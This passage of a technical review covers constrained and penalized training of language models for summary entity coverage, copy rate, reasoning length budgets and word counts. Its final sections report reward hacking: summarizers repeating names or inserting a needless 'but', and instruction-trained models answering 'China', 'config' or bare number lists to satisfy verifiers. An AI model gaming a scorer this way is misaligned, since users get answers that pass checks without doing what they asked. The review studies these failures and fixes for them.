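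The summaries were less informative about these later entities, though. The constrained DistilGPT2 scored 3.36 for names in sentences 3 and 4, and 3.29 for names in sentences 5 and 6, while SD2 scored 2.81 and 2.68. These ratings are only roughly comparable with the 3.92 for reference entities, because the raters had no reference summary this time.

### Copy rate

Control tokens had almost no effect on DistilGPT2's copying. It copied closely over 99% of the time when asked to, and about as often when asked for medium or little copying. Constrained training changed this on most of the tests. The table gives the bin % before and after constrained training.

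| Model and dataset | Medium copying requested | Least copying requested |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, Newsroom-b | 8.49 → 97.65 | 26.03 → 98.88 |
| DistilGPT2, Newsroom-b | 0.47 → 72.48 | 0.37 → 87.09 |
| Pointer-generator, CNN/DailyMail | 1.42 → 75.10 | 0.21 → 48.62 |
| DistilGPT2, CNN/DailyMail | 1.93 → 62.60 | 0.01 → 1.94 |

On Newsroom-b, DistilGPT2's compliance with requests for the least copying rose from 0.37% to 87.09%. On CNN/DailyMail, the same method left it almost unable to write a summary in the least-copied bin. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where only 4.56% of CNN/DailyMail summaries fall in that bin, compared with 28.52% of Newsroom-b summaries.

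Constraining the average cost probably makes the shortage worse. If training requests follow the reference summaries, a model that misses every request for the least-copied bin by one bin, and meets all the others, has an average cost of 0.0456 / 3, or about 0.015, on CNN/DailyMail. On Newsroom-b, the same failure would give an average cost of 0.095, so the multiplier would rise about six times as fast. The model would also have six times as many such requests to learn from.

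Scarce examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the pointer-generator reached 48.62% with the same CNN/DailyMail articles. Its quality fell more, however, with a BERTScore of 41.77 for requests to copy closely and 34.22 for requests to copy least. DistilGPT2's score fell only from 43.23 to 42.03, but it mostly failed to meet the request. On Newsroom-b, where both models usually met the request, human raters found more factual errors in summaries that copied less.

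In a separate test on 100 articles from each dataset, annotators ranked three summaries of each article, one for each copy-rate request, by how abstractive they were. The table shows how often their average ranking matched the requests.

| Model and dataset | All three in the right order | Least-copied request ranked above close copying |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, Newsroom-b | 84% | 96% |
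| DistilGPT2, Newsroom-b | 86% | 98% |
| Pointer-generator, CNN/DailyMail | 66% | 94% |
| DistilGPT2, CNN/DailyMail | 66% | 92% |

Random ranking would put all three in the right order about 17% of the time. The last row is surprising, since DistilGPT2 reached the least-copied bin in only 1.94% of cases on CNN/DailyMail. Its summaries evidently copied less on request, but still too much for that bin. Even so, annotators could often tell the summaries meant to copy least from the medium ones. If those two had looked alike, annotators would have put all three in the right order only about half the time.

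### Learned multipliers against tuned fixed penalties

To test whether learning the penalty weights helps, Chan and colleagues also trained DistilGPT2 with fixed weights tuned on validation data. For length, the weight on bin distance was 0.4, so the penalty for missing by one bin was equivalent to a 0.04 drop in BERTScore. For copy rate, the best weight was 0.3 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.4 on Newsroom-b.

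| Test | Tuned fixed penalties | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Length, bin % | 69.71 | 70.13 |
| Requested names mentioned, % | 94.46 | 93.37 |
| QA-F1 | 35.72 | 36.00 |
| Newsroom-b, medium copying, bin % | 72.37 | 72.48 |
| Newsroom-b, least copying, bin % | 80.95 | 87.09 |
| CNN/DailyMail, medium copying, bin % | 55.67 | 62.60 |
| CNN/DailyMail, least copying, bin % | 2.09 | 1.94 |

Learned multipliers did clearly better in two of the seven comparisons, both on copy rate, by 6.1 and 6.9 points. In the others, the difference was at most 1.1 points, and fixed penalties did slightly better on names. For close copying, which the table omits, both methods exceeded 99% on both datasets. Chan and colleagues say their method outperformed fixed penalties on length and performed similarly on copy rate, but judging by the figures, the reverse seems true. The length difference of 0.42 points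 is about 48 of the 11,490 test summaries.

The copy-rate gains did not lower summary quality. BERTScore was slightly higher with learned multipliers, by 0.35 to 0.81 points, in all six combinations of dataset and requested bin. But the comparison covers only DistilGPT2, and each system has a single result, with no measure of variation across training runs. A gain of six points in two settings is therefore modest evidence that learned multipliers produce better summaries.

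The practical advantage of not having to search for fixed weights is more certain. For entities or copy rate, testing every combination of five values for each of the three fixed weights would take 125 training runs, and the best copy-rate weights differed between the two datasets.

### How far the models fell short of the constraints

The entity constraint required an average QA-F1 of 90 out of 100, but the constrained DistilGPT2 scored 36.00 on test data and the pointer-generator 30.38. A perfect score may be unattainable, since even human reference summaries fell short of one when scored with Eyal and colleagues' question-answering model. Chan and colleagues trained their own model further, so its maximum score could differ, but question-answering errors are unlikely to explain DistilGPT2's 54-point shortfall.

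The questions also cover every name in the reference summary, although the user requested only those that also occur in the first 400 words of the article. To answer nearly all the questions, a summary would have to include almost the same facts about the same people as the human-written reference.

The exact value of a threshold matters little when it is this far above the achieved score. With a QA-F1 of 0.36, the shortfall is 0.54 for a threshold of 0.9 and 0.44 for one of 0.8. The multiplier keeps rising in both cases, and the higher threshold makes it rise only about 23% faster. Training therefore rewards any improvement in QA-F1, with a weight that grows over time.

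The length and copy-rate constraints required an average cost of zero, which the models did not achieve on test data either. Each length miss has a cost of at least 0.1, and DistilGPT2 missed 29.87% of the time, so its average cost was at least 0.030. The pointer-generator came closer, with an average cost of at least 0.006. When asked for the least copying, DistilGPT2 had an average cost of at least 0.043 on Newsroom-b and 0.327 on CNN/DailyMail. The measured compliance rate is therefore a better guide to how often such a model will comply than the threshold, which is only the target the researchers set.

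### Later training for coverage

Researchers have since trained larger models to control what a text covers, often using a content score directly as the reward. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses this approach to train Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o lists the claims in each generated note, and a program compares them with reference claims to compute F1. Unlike QA-F1, this score can cover symptoms, doses and other facts that are not names. It also penalizes unsupported additions, because they lower precision.

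The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. One variant sets the reward to zero whenever F1 is below 0.6. This cutoff applies to each note separately and gives no credit for progress below the limit. If every note in a group scores between 0.3 and 0.5, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A learned multiplier would still favor the higher-scoring notes.

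For summaries of several news articles, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses short topic labels as a stand-in for the full documents. A model extracts five key words or phrases from each article before training, which saves computation later. GRPO was still highly sensitive to the step size, so leaving out the multipliers does not remove the need for tuning.

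These methods improve coverage in general, whereas Chan and colleagues let the user choose whom the summary should cover. EntSUM, which became available after their study, is a better test of such requests. Urlana and colleagues list it as containing 2,788 human-annotated summaries of New York Times articles, with each summary about a particular person or organization.

*VerIF* (2025) trains one model on length, keyword, format, content and style requirements together, using both program checks and judgments by a language model. Compliance improved most clearly on the types of requirement included in training, such as length, keywords and content. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that programs can check, the full method scored 84.5%, compared with 76.2% without the program checks and 74.7% without the language model.

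Some of the improvement extended to types of requirement absent from the training data. But *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar requirements, found that most models overfit to a small set of requirements and generalize poorly to others. Training a model on length and keywords therefore may not teach it to control its copy rate.

### Later training for copy rate

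In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) later increased copying deliberately, to get models to answer questions from a supplied document instead of from memory. They prompted models to build answers from the document's sentences, and used coverage and fragment density to select answers that copied heavily. They then used DPO to train models to prefer these answers to more freely worded ones.

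The method started from only 365 questions and documents but was much more accurate than earlier approaches. On FaithEval, a test whose documents contradict common knowledge, Llama 3 8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for a method that used 18,000 training examples. Copying may not account for all of the improvement. Where the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the others, so the training also taught the model which conclusions to draw.

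Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used a fixed penalty to discourage copying. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to simplify sentences. The reward was based on SARI, which measures how well the model adds, deletes and keeps words. They subtracted 0.5 from this score, which runs from 0 to 1, when the output was identical to the source but the reference was not. The trained models averaged about 0.5 on the Catalan version of the training collection, so the penalty would remove most or all of a typical reward.

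However, the model can avoid this penalty by changing a single word, whereas Chan and colleagues' bins also account for partial copying. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues do not report how often the model copied before or after training, so their results do not show whether the penalty reduced copying.

Training examples can change the copy rate without a penalty term. *SCURank* (2026) reports that small models trained on summaries from diverse large language models copied less on CNN/DailyMail than those trained on the study's baseline data, though still more than the large models or human writers. This fits the contrast between Newsroom-b and CNN/DailyMail, where control was far better on the dataset with more abstractive examples.

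Using a larger or newer model does not solve the problem by itself. In *Not too long do read* (2025), all the language models tested, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, by default reused more of the source's wording than human researchers did when writing very short summaries of scientific abstracts. Model size also does not reliably predict how well a model follows a requested copy rate.

Ryu and colleagues (2025) measured the average error in the share of reused words when a single prompt requested several attributes. They compared prompted models with a version of BART they had trained on the MACSum data with hard and soft prompts.

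| Model | Error on news (percentage points) | Error on meetings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B parameters, trained | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B, prompted | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B, prompted | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B, prompted | 8.0 | 6.4 |

On news, the 70-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models did considerably better on meetings, but the largest only slightly outperformed the trained BART, which has less than 1% as many parameters.

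## Holding output length to a budget

Length penalties became important again with reasoning models, whose working can run to many thousands of tokens. Developers usually train these models on mathematics and programming with a reward for a correct final answer, and longer working tends to raise accuracy. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the company Mistral's first reasoning model, measured this on variants of one model whose outputs averaged 1,500 to 8,000 tokens. The reward rose with the logarithm of the length, so each doubling in length added roughly the same amount of reward. Training for correctness alone therefore tends to lengthen outputs, and every extra token adds to the computation and waiting time.

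The limit serves a different purpose here than in summarization. Few users care whether the reasoning has exactly 2,000 tokens, as long as the average cost is acceptable, so a constraint on average length suits this task better than it suits an advertisement with a word limit.

### Fixed penalties

Mistral's researchers used a mild penalty for outputs that approach the cutoff, the length at which the system stops the model. The penalty grows linearly from 0 to 0.1 across a buffer zone just before the cutoff. With a cutoff of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, an output of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.05. A correctly formatted output earns 1 if its answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so even the longest correct answer scores much higher than a wrong one. The penalty mainly encourages the model to finish in time, because an interrupted output has no answer to grade. The researchers wanted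 outputs to keep growing, and raised the penalty-free length from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added "Think for N tokens" to each training prompt, with N between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − actual length|

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A second version, L1-Max, treats N as an upper limit. Wrong answers get no reward, and a correct answer gets 0.5 at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer.

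On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in this figure. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18.4%. Another 500 training steps lowered it to 10.0% but hardly changed the 3% figure. Before this extra training, the average was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, subjects the training did not cover. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards in a commercial model, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

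A fixed weight can easily be too large. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its average output on grade-school math problems had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward, calculated from these figures, rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

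In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) penalized Qwen3-4B in proportion to the length of its outputs. The outputs first became shorter and then longer again, mainly because the wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. They also found that length affects accuracy mostly on problems that a model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

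Several recent systems therefore vary the penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems the model rarely solves. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) combines a similar rule with a budget within which length isn't penalized, and omits the length penalty entirely in some training phases. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) applies length pressure only to correct answers, which made a 35-billion-parameter model's outputs much shorter at a similar reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), several problems share one budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems, so a longer solution to the first leaves less room for the others.

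### LACONIC: a multiplier that follows the average length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, replaced the fixed weight with a learned multiplier. They constrain the average output length over the training problems to be at most a budget B, so the model can use more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones. As in other constrained training, they alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier, but they change the cost function and cap the multiplier.

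The obvious cost for an output of L tokens with a budget of B, (L − B)/B, rewards the model for shortening outputs that are already within budget. An output 50% over budget has a cost of 0.5, and one at half the budget has a cost of −0.5. The score is the reward minus λ times the cost, so with any positive multiplier λ, every token the model leaves out raises its score. Suppose B is 2,000, λ is 0.2, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in 2,000 tokens. A 2,000-token attempt scores 0.1 on average, whereas an empty output scores 0.2.

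Liu and colleagues train with GRPO, which can magnify this effect. Their version subtracts the group's average from each output's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers of 300 and 500 tokens, and λ is only 0.01. Their scores are 0.0085 and 0.0075, which become +1 and −1. If one answer were right and the other wrong, they would also receive +1 and −1. So when all the answers in a group are wrong, training favors some over others based on length alone, however small λ is.

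In theory, the multiplier corrects this by falling when the average length drops below the budget, but it may fall too slowly. With a step size of 0.002, it can fall by at most 0.002 per update. When Liu and colleagues tried the unclipped cost on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, outputs shrank to fewer than ten tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and ended up performing almost as well as one trained on their own cost. On another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, the unclipped cost gave 47.37% accuracy with 3,281 tokens, while their own cost gave 48.33% with 2,119.

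Their version sets the cost to zero within the budget:

c = max(0, (L − B)/B)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, outputs of 500 and 1,900 tokens receive no penalty, and one of 3,000 receives a penalty of 0.5. In the earlier example, the empty output now scores 0 and the serious attempt still scores 0.1.

After each batch, they update the multiplier from the batch's mean length L̄:

λ ← λ + η (L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

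If the mean is 3,000 and the step size η is 0.002, λ rises by 0.001. This update uses the unclipped lengths, so short outputs can offset long ones. If the mean stays below the budget, λ falls to zero and training continues as ordinary GRPO, with no length penalty.

The ceiling prevents the model from learning to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0. A correct answer that exceeds the budget scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B, which is positive only if:

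λ < B/(L − B)

This limit is strictest for the longest output that training allows, Lmax. Liu and colleagues therefore set:

Λ = B/(Lmax − B)

If Lmax is 4,000, the ceiling is 1 for a budget of 2,000 and one third for a budget of 1,000. At the ceiling, a correct answer of maximum length scores the same as a wrong answer within the budget.

The ceiling also limits how strongly training can enforce the constraint. If outputs are still too long when λ reaches Λ, the penalty cannot rise further. The proof that the method converges to a compliant policy assumes this does not happen. Liu and colleagues also prove that clipping the cost lowers the achievable reward by at most B/Lmax. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, this bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, but the measured losses were far smaller.

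The ceiling is desirable if an overlong answer is as useless to the user as a wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven rewards for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. A fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget, even on a successful task, generally produced the best compliance. A gradual penalty more often produced the most successes within a given budget.

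### How the budget carried over to test problems

Liu and colleagues tested DeepScaleR-1.5B on four sets of mathematics problems. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |

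LACONIC cut output length by 52% and lost 0.78 points of accuracy. The length penalty caused only part of this reduction, because training also stopped every output at about 4,000 tokens. Ordinary GRPO with the same cutoff removed 1,692 tokens, compared with LACONIC's 2,714. LACONIC's outputs were 29% shorter than ordinary GRPO's, and its accuracy was 1.9 points higher.

Learning the multiplier made a larger difference here than in Chan and colleagues' summarization tests. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a fixed multiplier of 0.01 left outputs at 2,897 tokens, and one of 0.05 cut them to 1,528 but lowered accuracy to 41.53%. The learned multiplier achieved 47.05% with 1,643 tokens. The gap may arise because a fixed multiplier continues to penalize long answers to hard problems after the average length has met the budget. But Liu and colleagues tried only three fixed values, so a finer search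 might narrow it. The learned multiplier's step size mattered little, as changing it from 0.001 to 0.01 with a budget of 1,500 altered accuracy by less than a point.

During training, the average length settled near the budget. On the test problems, it always exceeded the budget, and by proportionally more when the budget was smaller.

| Training budget | Average tokens in tests | Excess |
|---|---|---|
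| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% |

The excess depends heavily on the choice of problems. With the 2,000-token budget, the model averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark, 1,869 on Minerva, 2,448 on OlympiadBench and 3,976 on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. A mix of MATH and AIME problems with about 18% from AIME would average 2,000 tokens. Another likely cause is the cutoff, which was about 4,000 tokens in training but 32,000 in the tests, so some test answers could be far longer than any the model could write in training.

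Training with a budget therefore makes outputs shorter, but it does not guarantee the same average length on other problems. A developer who needs an average of 2,000 tokens should train on a mix of problems similar to those the model will face in use, or measure the average and adjust the budget. On these four benchmarks, a budget somewhat below 1,500 would probably have produced about that average.

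One model can serve several budgets if the prompt states the budget, as in Aggarwal and Welleck's work. However, Lamb and colleagues point out that with a single constraint across all budgets, a model can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying under the generous ones. Two of their rewards avoid this by using a separate learned multiplier for each budget.

### LEASH and PALU

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a one-sided cost with a multiplier that follows the average length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The method subtracts the length penalty from this reward, then limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Much like LACONIC's ceiling, this limit ensures that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. It also means that wrong answers, which are already at −1, receive no length penalty.

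Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a target of 4,000 tokens. The multiplier rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By the end of training, outputs averaged about 2,000 tokens. On four sets of competition problems, however, the trained model averaged 5,873 tokens, down from 15,727 before training, while accuracy went from 33.1% to 33.9%. These outputs were probably longer than those in training because the problems were harder. The cutoff cannot explain the difference, since it was about 32,000 tokens in both cases. On two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model averaged 3,908 and 2,222 tokens, both within the target.

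They also compared learned multipliers with fixed ones:

| Model and target | Fixed multiplier | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The learned multiplier did better than the fixed one in the first two settings and almost the same in the third. Each fixed multiplier was set to the learned one's starting value, so these results don't show how a tuned fixed multiplier would have done.

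Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reversed the problem with PALU, a method that makes outputs as short as possible while keeping accuracy on each training problem at 80% or more. A learned multiplier would need careful tuning and many updates, so they replaced it with a switch that sets a separate token budget for each problem.

Every problem starts with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Each time a problem comes up again, the program checks how often the model solved it in the previous round. With eight attempts, at least seven must have been correct for the program to lower the budget. It lowers the budget by the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median one. If these had 6,000 and 4,500 tokens, the budget would fall by 1,500. If too few attempts were correct, the budget returns to 16,000. The system stops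 the model when the budget runs out, so an unfinished answer gets no reward.

With the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PALU reduced the average output length over five benchmarks from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way without shrinking budgets, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for much of the accuracy gain.

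All three methods have results for this starting model on AIME 2024:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 30.0% → 24.2% | 15,218 → 5,140 |
| LEASH, target 4,000 | 31.4% → 30.4% | 16,722 → 6,779 |
| PALU, accuracy floor 80% | 28.5% → 40.0% | 16,590 → 7,132 |

The methods with shorter outputs also had lower accuracy. The table does not show which method is best, because the methods differ in their training problems and amount of training. PALU suits a developer who mainly wants to protect accuracy, but the developer can't choose the final length in advance.

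### Training a model to hit a word count

A writer who asks for 500 words wants a length close to 500, and wants it in words. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models for such requests with GRPO, using 8,732 prompts in English and Chinese that asked for 10 to 4,000 words. The reward is:

reward = max(0, 1 − |actual − requested| / requested)

If the request is for 100 words, a text of 80 or 120 words gets a reward of 0.8, and a text of 200 words or more gets 0.

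The second part of the method teaches the model to recognize length, since models often misjudge how much they have written. The researchers take texts the model produced during training, add the question "Count how many words are in the text above?", and train the model by maximum likelihood to give the correct number. A program can compute this number exactly, so even a text that missed its requested length is a valid example of its actual length. The counting loss starts with a weight of 0.01, which falls gradually to zero so that the length reward dominates later.

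The table shows length scores out of 100 on LIFEBENCH for targets under 4,000 words. Supervised training means maximum likelihood training on example answers.

| Model | Before training | Supervised training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

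Supervised training lowered the score of every model. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it offers only positive examples, with no violations for the model to learn to avoid. The length reward alone accounts for about two thirds of LARFT's average improvement, and learning to count accounts for the rest. Even the best model missed the requested length by 10.8% on average, which is 54 words for a 500-word text.

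Training on the counting task alone barely changed scores, which went from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Models that were then trained with the length reward scored 3.9 points higher on average than models without the counting stage, but 3.0 points lower than models trained with LARFT, which teaches both skills together.

The researchers also tried to predict the final length from the model's activations at the first generated token. The predictions were most accurate for LARFT, which the researchers interpreted as better planning. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the prompt already contains the requested length. If a model follows requests more closely, information about the request will predict the final length better even if the model plans no differently.

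The reward depends only on length. To protect quality, Zhang and colleagues discarded highly repetitive outputs and added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. On a test of long texts, quality scores rose for three of the four models and fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 62.9 to 62.4.

General abilities fell by only 1.45 points on average. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest drop on general knowledge, grade-school math and science questions was 2.02 points, but in their results Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on the math problems. The length reward alone lowered the math score to 74.2%, so the counting task probably did not cause the drop.

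## When the penalty is satisfied and the request is not

A program that scores outputs can reward only what it measures. If a model raises its score without doing what the user asked, training makes that behavior more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues encountered it in two of their three tasks and added a constraint against it both times.

### Repeated names and the word "but"

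In the entity task, the cost depends on which words the question-answering model picks from the summary. Chan and colleagues found that the summarizer began to repeat requested names within a sentence. Each of these names is the right answer to at least one question, and the question-answering model is more likely to pick a name that appears more often. For example, "Brice Robin says Brice Robin has seen no video" includes the name twice, but the second mention adds no information.

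The existing repetition penalty missed repeated names because it counts repeated three-word sequences, and most names have only one or two words. Chan and colleagues added a constraint on the share of sentences that repeat a requested name, with a threshold of zero.

The second exploit appeared in the copy-rate task, where the models often inserted "but" into copied passages that contained no contrast. Suppose a summary copies the sentence "The prosecutor resigned on Monday after protests". The sentence forms one fragment of seven words, so its density is 7. "The prosecutor resigned but on Monday after protests" has fragments of three and four words, so its density is (9 + 16) / 8 = 3.1, just low enough for the middle bin. If the user requested medium copying, the cost drops from 1/3 to zero. With the fixed weight of 0.3 that Chan and colleagues tuned for CNN/DailyMail, this drop would offset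 a loss of 0.1 points of BERTScore, which is probably more than the extra word takes away in similarity to the reference.

A program can't easily tell a proper "but" from an improper one, so Chan and colleagues used a crude rule that gives a penalty of 1 if the summary contains "but" and the reference summary does not, and 0 otherwise. The rule penalizes a real contrast if the human writer phrased it without "but", and it allows a false one if the reference contains "but" anywhere. Chan and colleagues say similar constraints could cover other connecting words if a model misuses them.

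With fixed penalties, each of these patches also needs its own weight. Chan and colleagues settled on 0.5 for repeated names and 0.3 for "but".

### Fewer copied words, more factual errors

A summary can also meet the copy-rate requirement without gaming it and still be wrong. Chan and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 100 Newsroom-b articles for factual consistency and rate, from 1 to 5, how well each summary kept the important information.

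| Requested copying | Factually consistent: pointer-generator / DistilGPT2 | Relevance: pointer-generator / DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 98% / 96% | 3.43 / 3.34 |
| Medium | 58% / 66% | 2.34 / 3.14 |
| Least | 52% / 66% | 2.00 / 2.99 |

The annotators agreed only moderately on factual consistency, but the drop in consistency from close to medium copying is too large to dismiss. In one example, Manchester United had announced a ten-year contract with Adidas according to the reference summary, but was "hoping to secure" a deal in the DistilGPT2 summary with the least copying.

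Chan and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of paraphrasing. New wording can introduce errors, while a sentence copied from an accurate article is usually true. The reward does little to prevent such errors, because a false sentence can resemble the reference summary. The pointer-generator nearly always met requests for medium or little copying, but roughly half of those summaries contained a factual error. DistilGPT2 met them less often, but its summaries were more accurate and more relevant.

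The results do not show how much of the damage came from constrained training, because the models rarely wrote summaries with little copying before that training, so there was no comparable set to check. But none of the constraints required the summary to be true, and a user who asks for fresh wording presumably expects a true summary too.

### Rewards from programs that check instructions

Newer models learn to follow many kinds of requirement through verifiers, programs or models that check whether an output meets a requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* supplied much of the material for this training. Its benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 kinds of requirement, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to real user requests. A separate set, IFTrain, has 29 kinds for training. The researchers used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward based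 only on how many requirements an answer met.

The model's IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One request asked for the price cut that would maximize a flower shop's profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "interview" five times, along with several other keywords. An overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold and included no calculation.

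In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word occurred more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward. Short answers score well here because many requirements limit what a text may contain, and a single word can hardly break such a limit.

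In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found similar answers from much stronger models. They had three language models rate how well each IFBench answer responded to the request itself, on a scale from 1 to 10. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request on its own, it gave a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the same request came with a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. IFBench counts the second answer as a success because it meets the requirement.

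Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more requirements tended to give worse answers. All of them answered well without the added requirements, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the pattern. The judges valued depth and creativity, so some loss of quality is unavoidable when a requirement, such as never repeating a word, leaves little room for either. Other requirements, such as including five numbers, do not prevent a model from explaining something.

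This comparison alone can't show that training caused the problem, because the models differ in many other ways. Three OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison, since their developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In each case, the later version met more requirements but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on verifier rewards alone. The average compliance rate rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

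### CALIF: keeping the answer plausible

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the verifier reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the added requirements and y the answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the requirements is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer maximizes:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

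The first term is high when the answer meets the requirements, and the verifier roughly measures it. The second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone, and nothing in the verifier reward corresponds to it. For example, Yoon and colleagues asked a model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. After training on verifier rewards, the model answered "config", which meets the requirement but is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a function does.

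The starting model can provide the missing term. A program gives the model the request without the requirements, then records the average log probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Adding a bonus that grows with this average created a new exploit. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write long, repetitive answers, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has occurred several times. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

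CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, one with the requirements and one without. Yoon and colleagues then compute the likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The first answer's likelihood, ℓ₀, becomes the lower bound and the second's, ℓ₁, the upper bound. If r is the share of requirements that a new answer meets and ℓ is its likelihood, the reward is:

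- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one requirement
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose the bounds ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are −2.0 and −1.0, and the prompt has two requirements. A bare list of keywords that meets both might have a likelihood of −5.0 and would get a reward of 1.0. A proper answer that meets both and has a likelihood of −1.5 gets 1.1. A repeated phrase with a likelihood of −0.5 gets no reward, even if it meets both. In the rare case that ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and only answers with likelihoods above ℓ₁ lose their reward.

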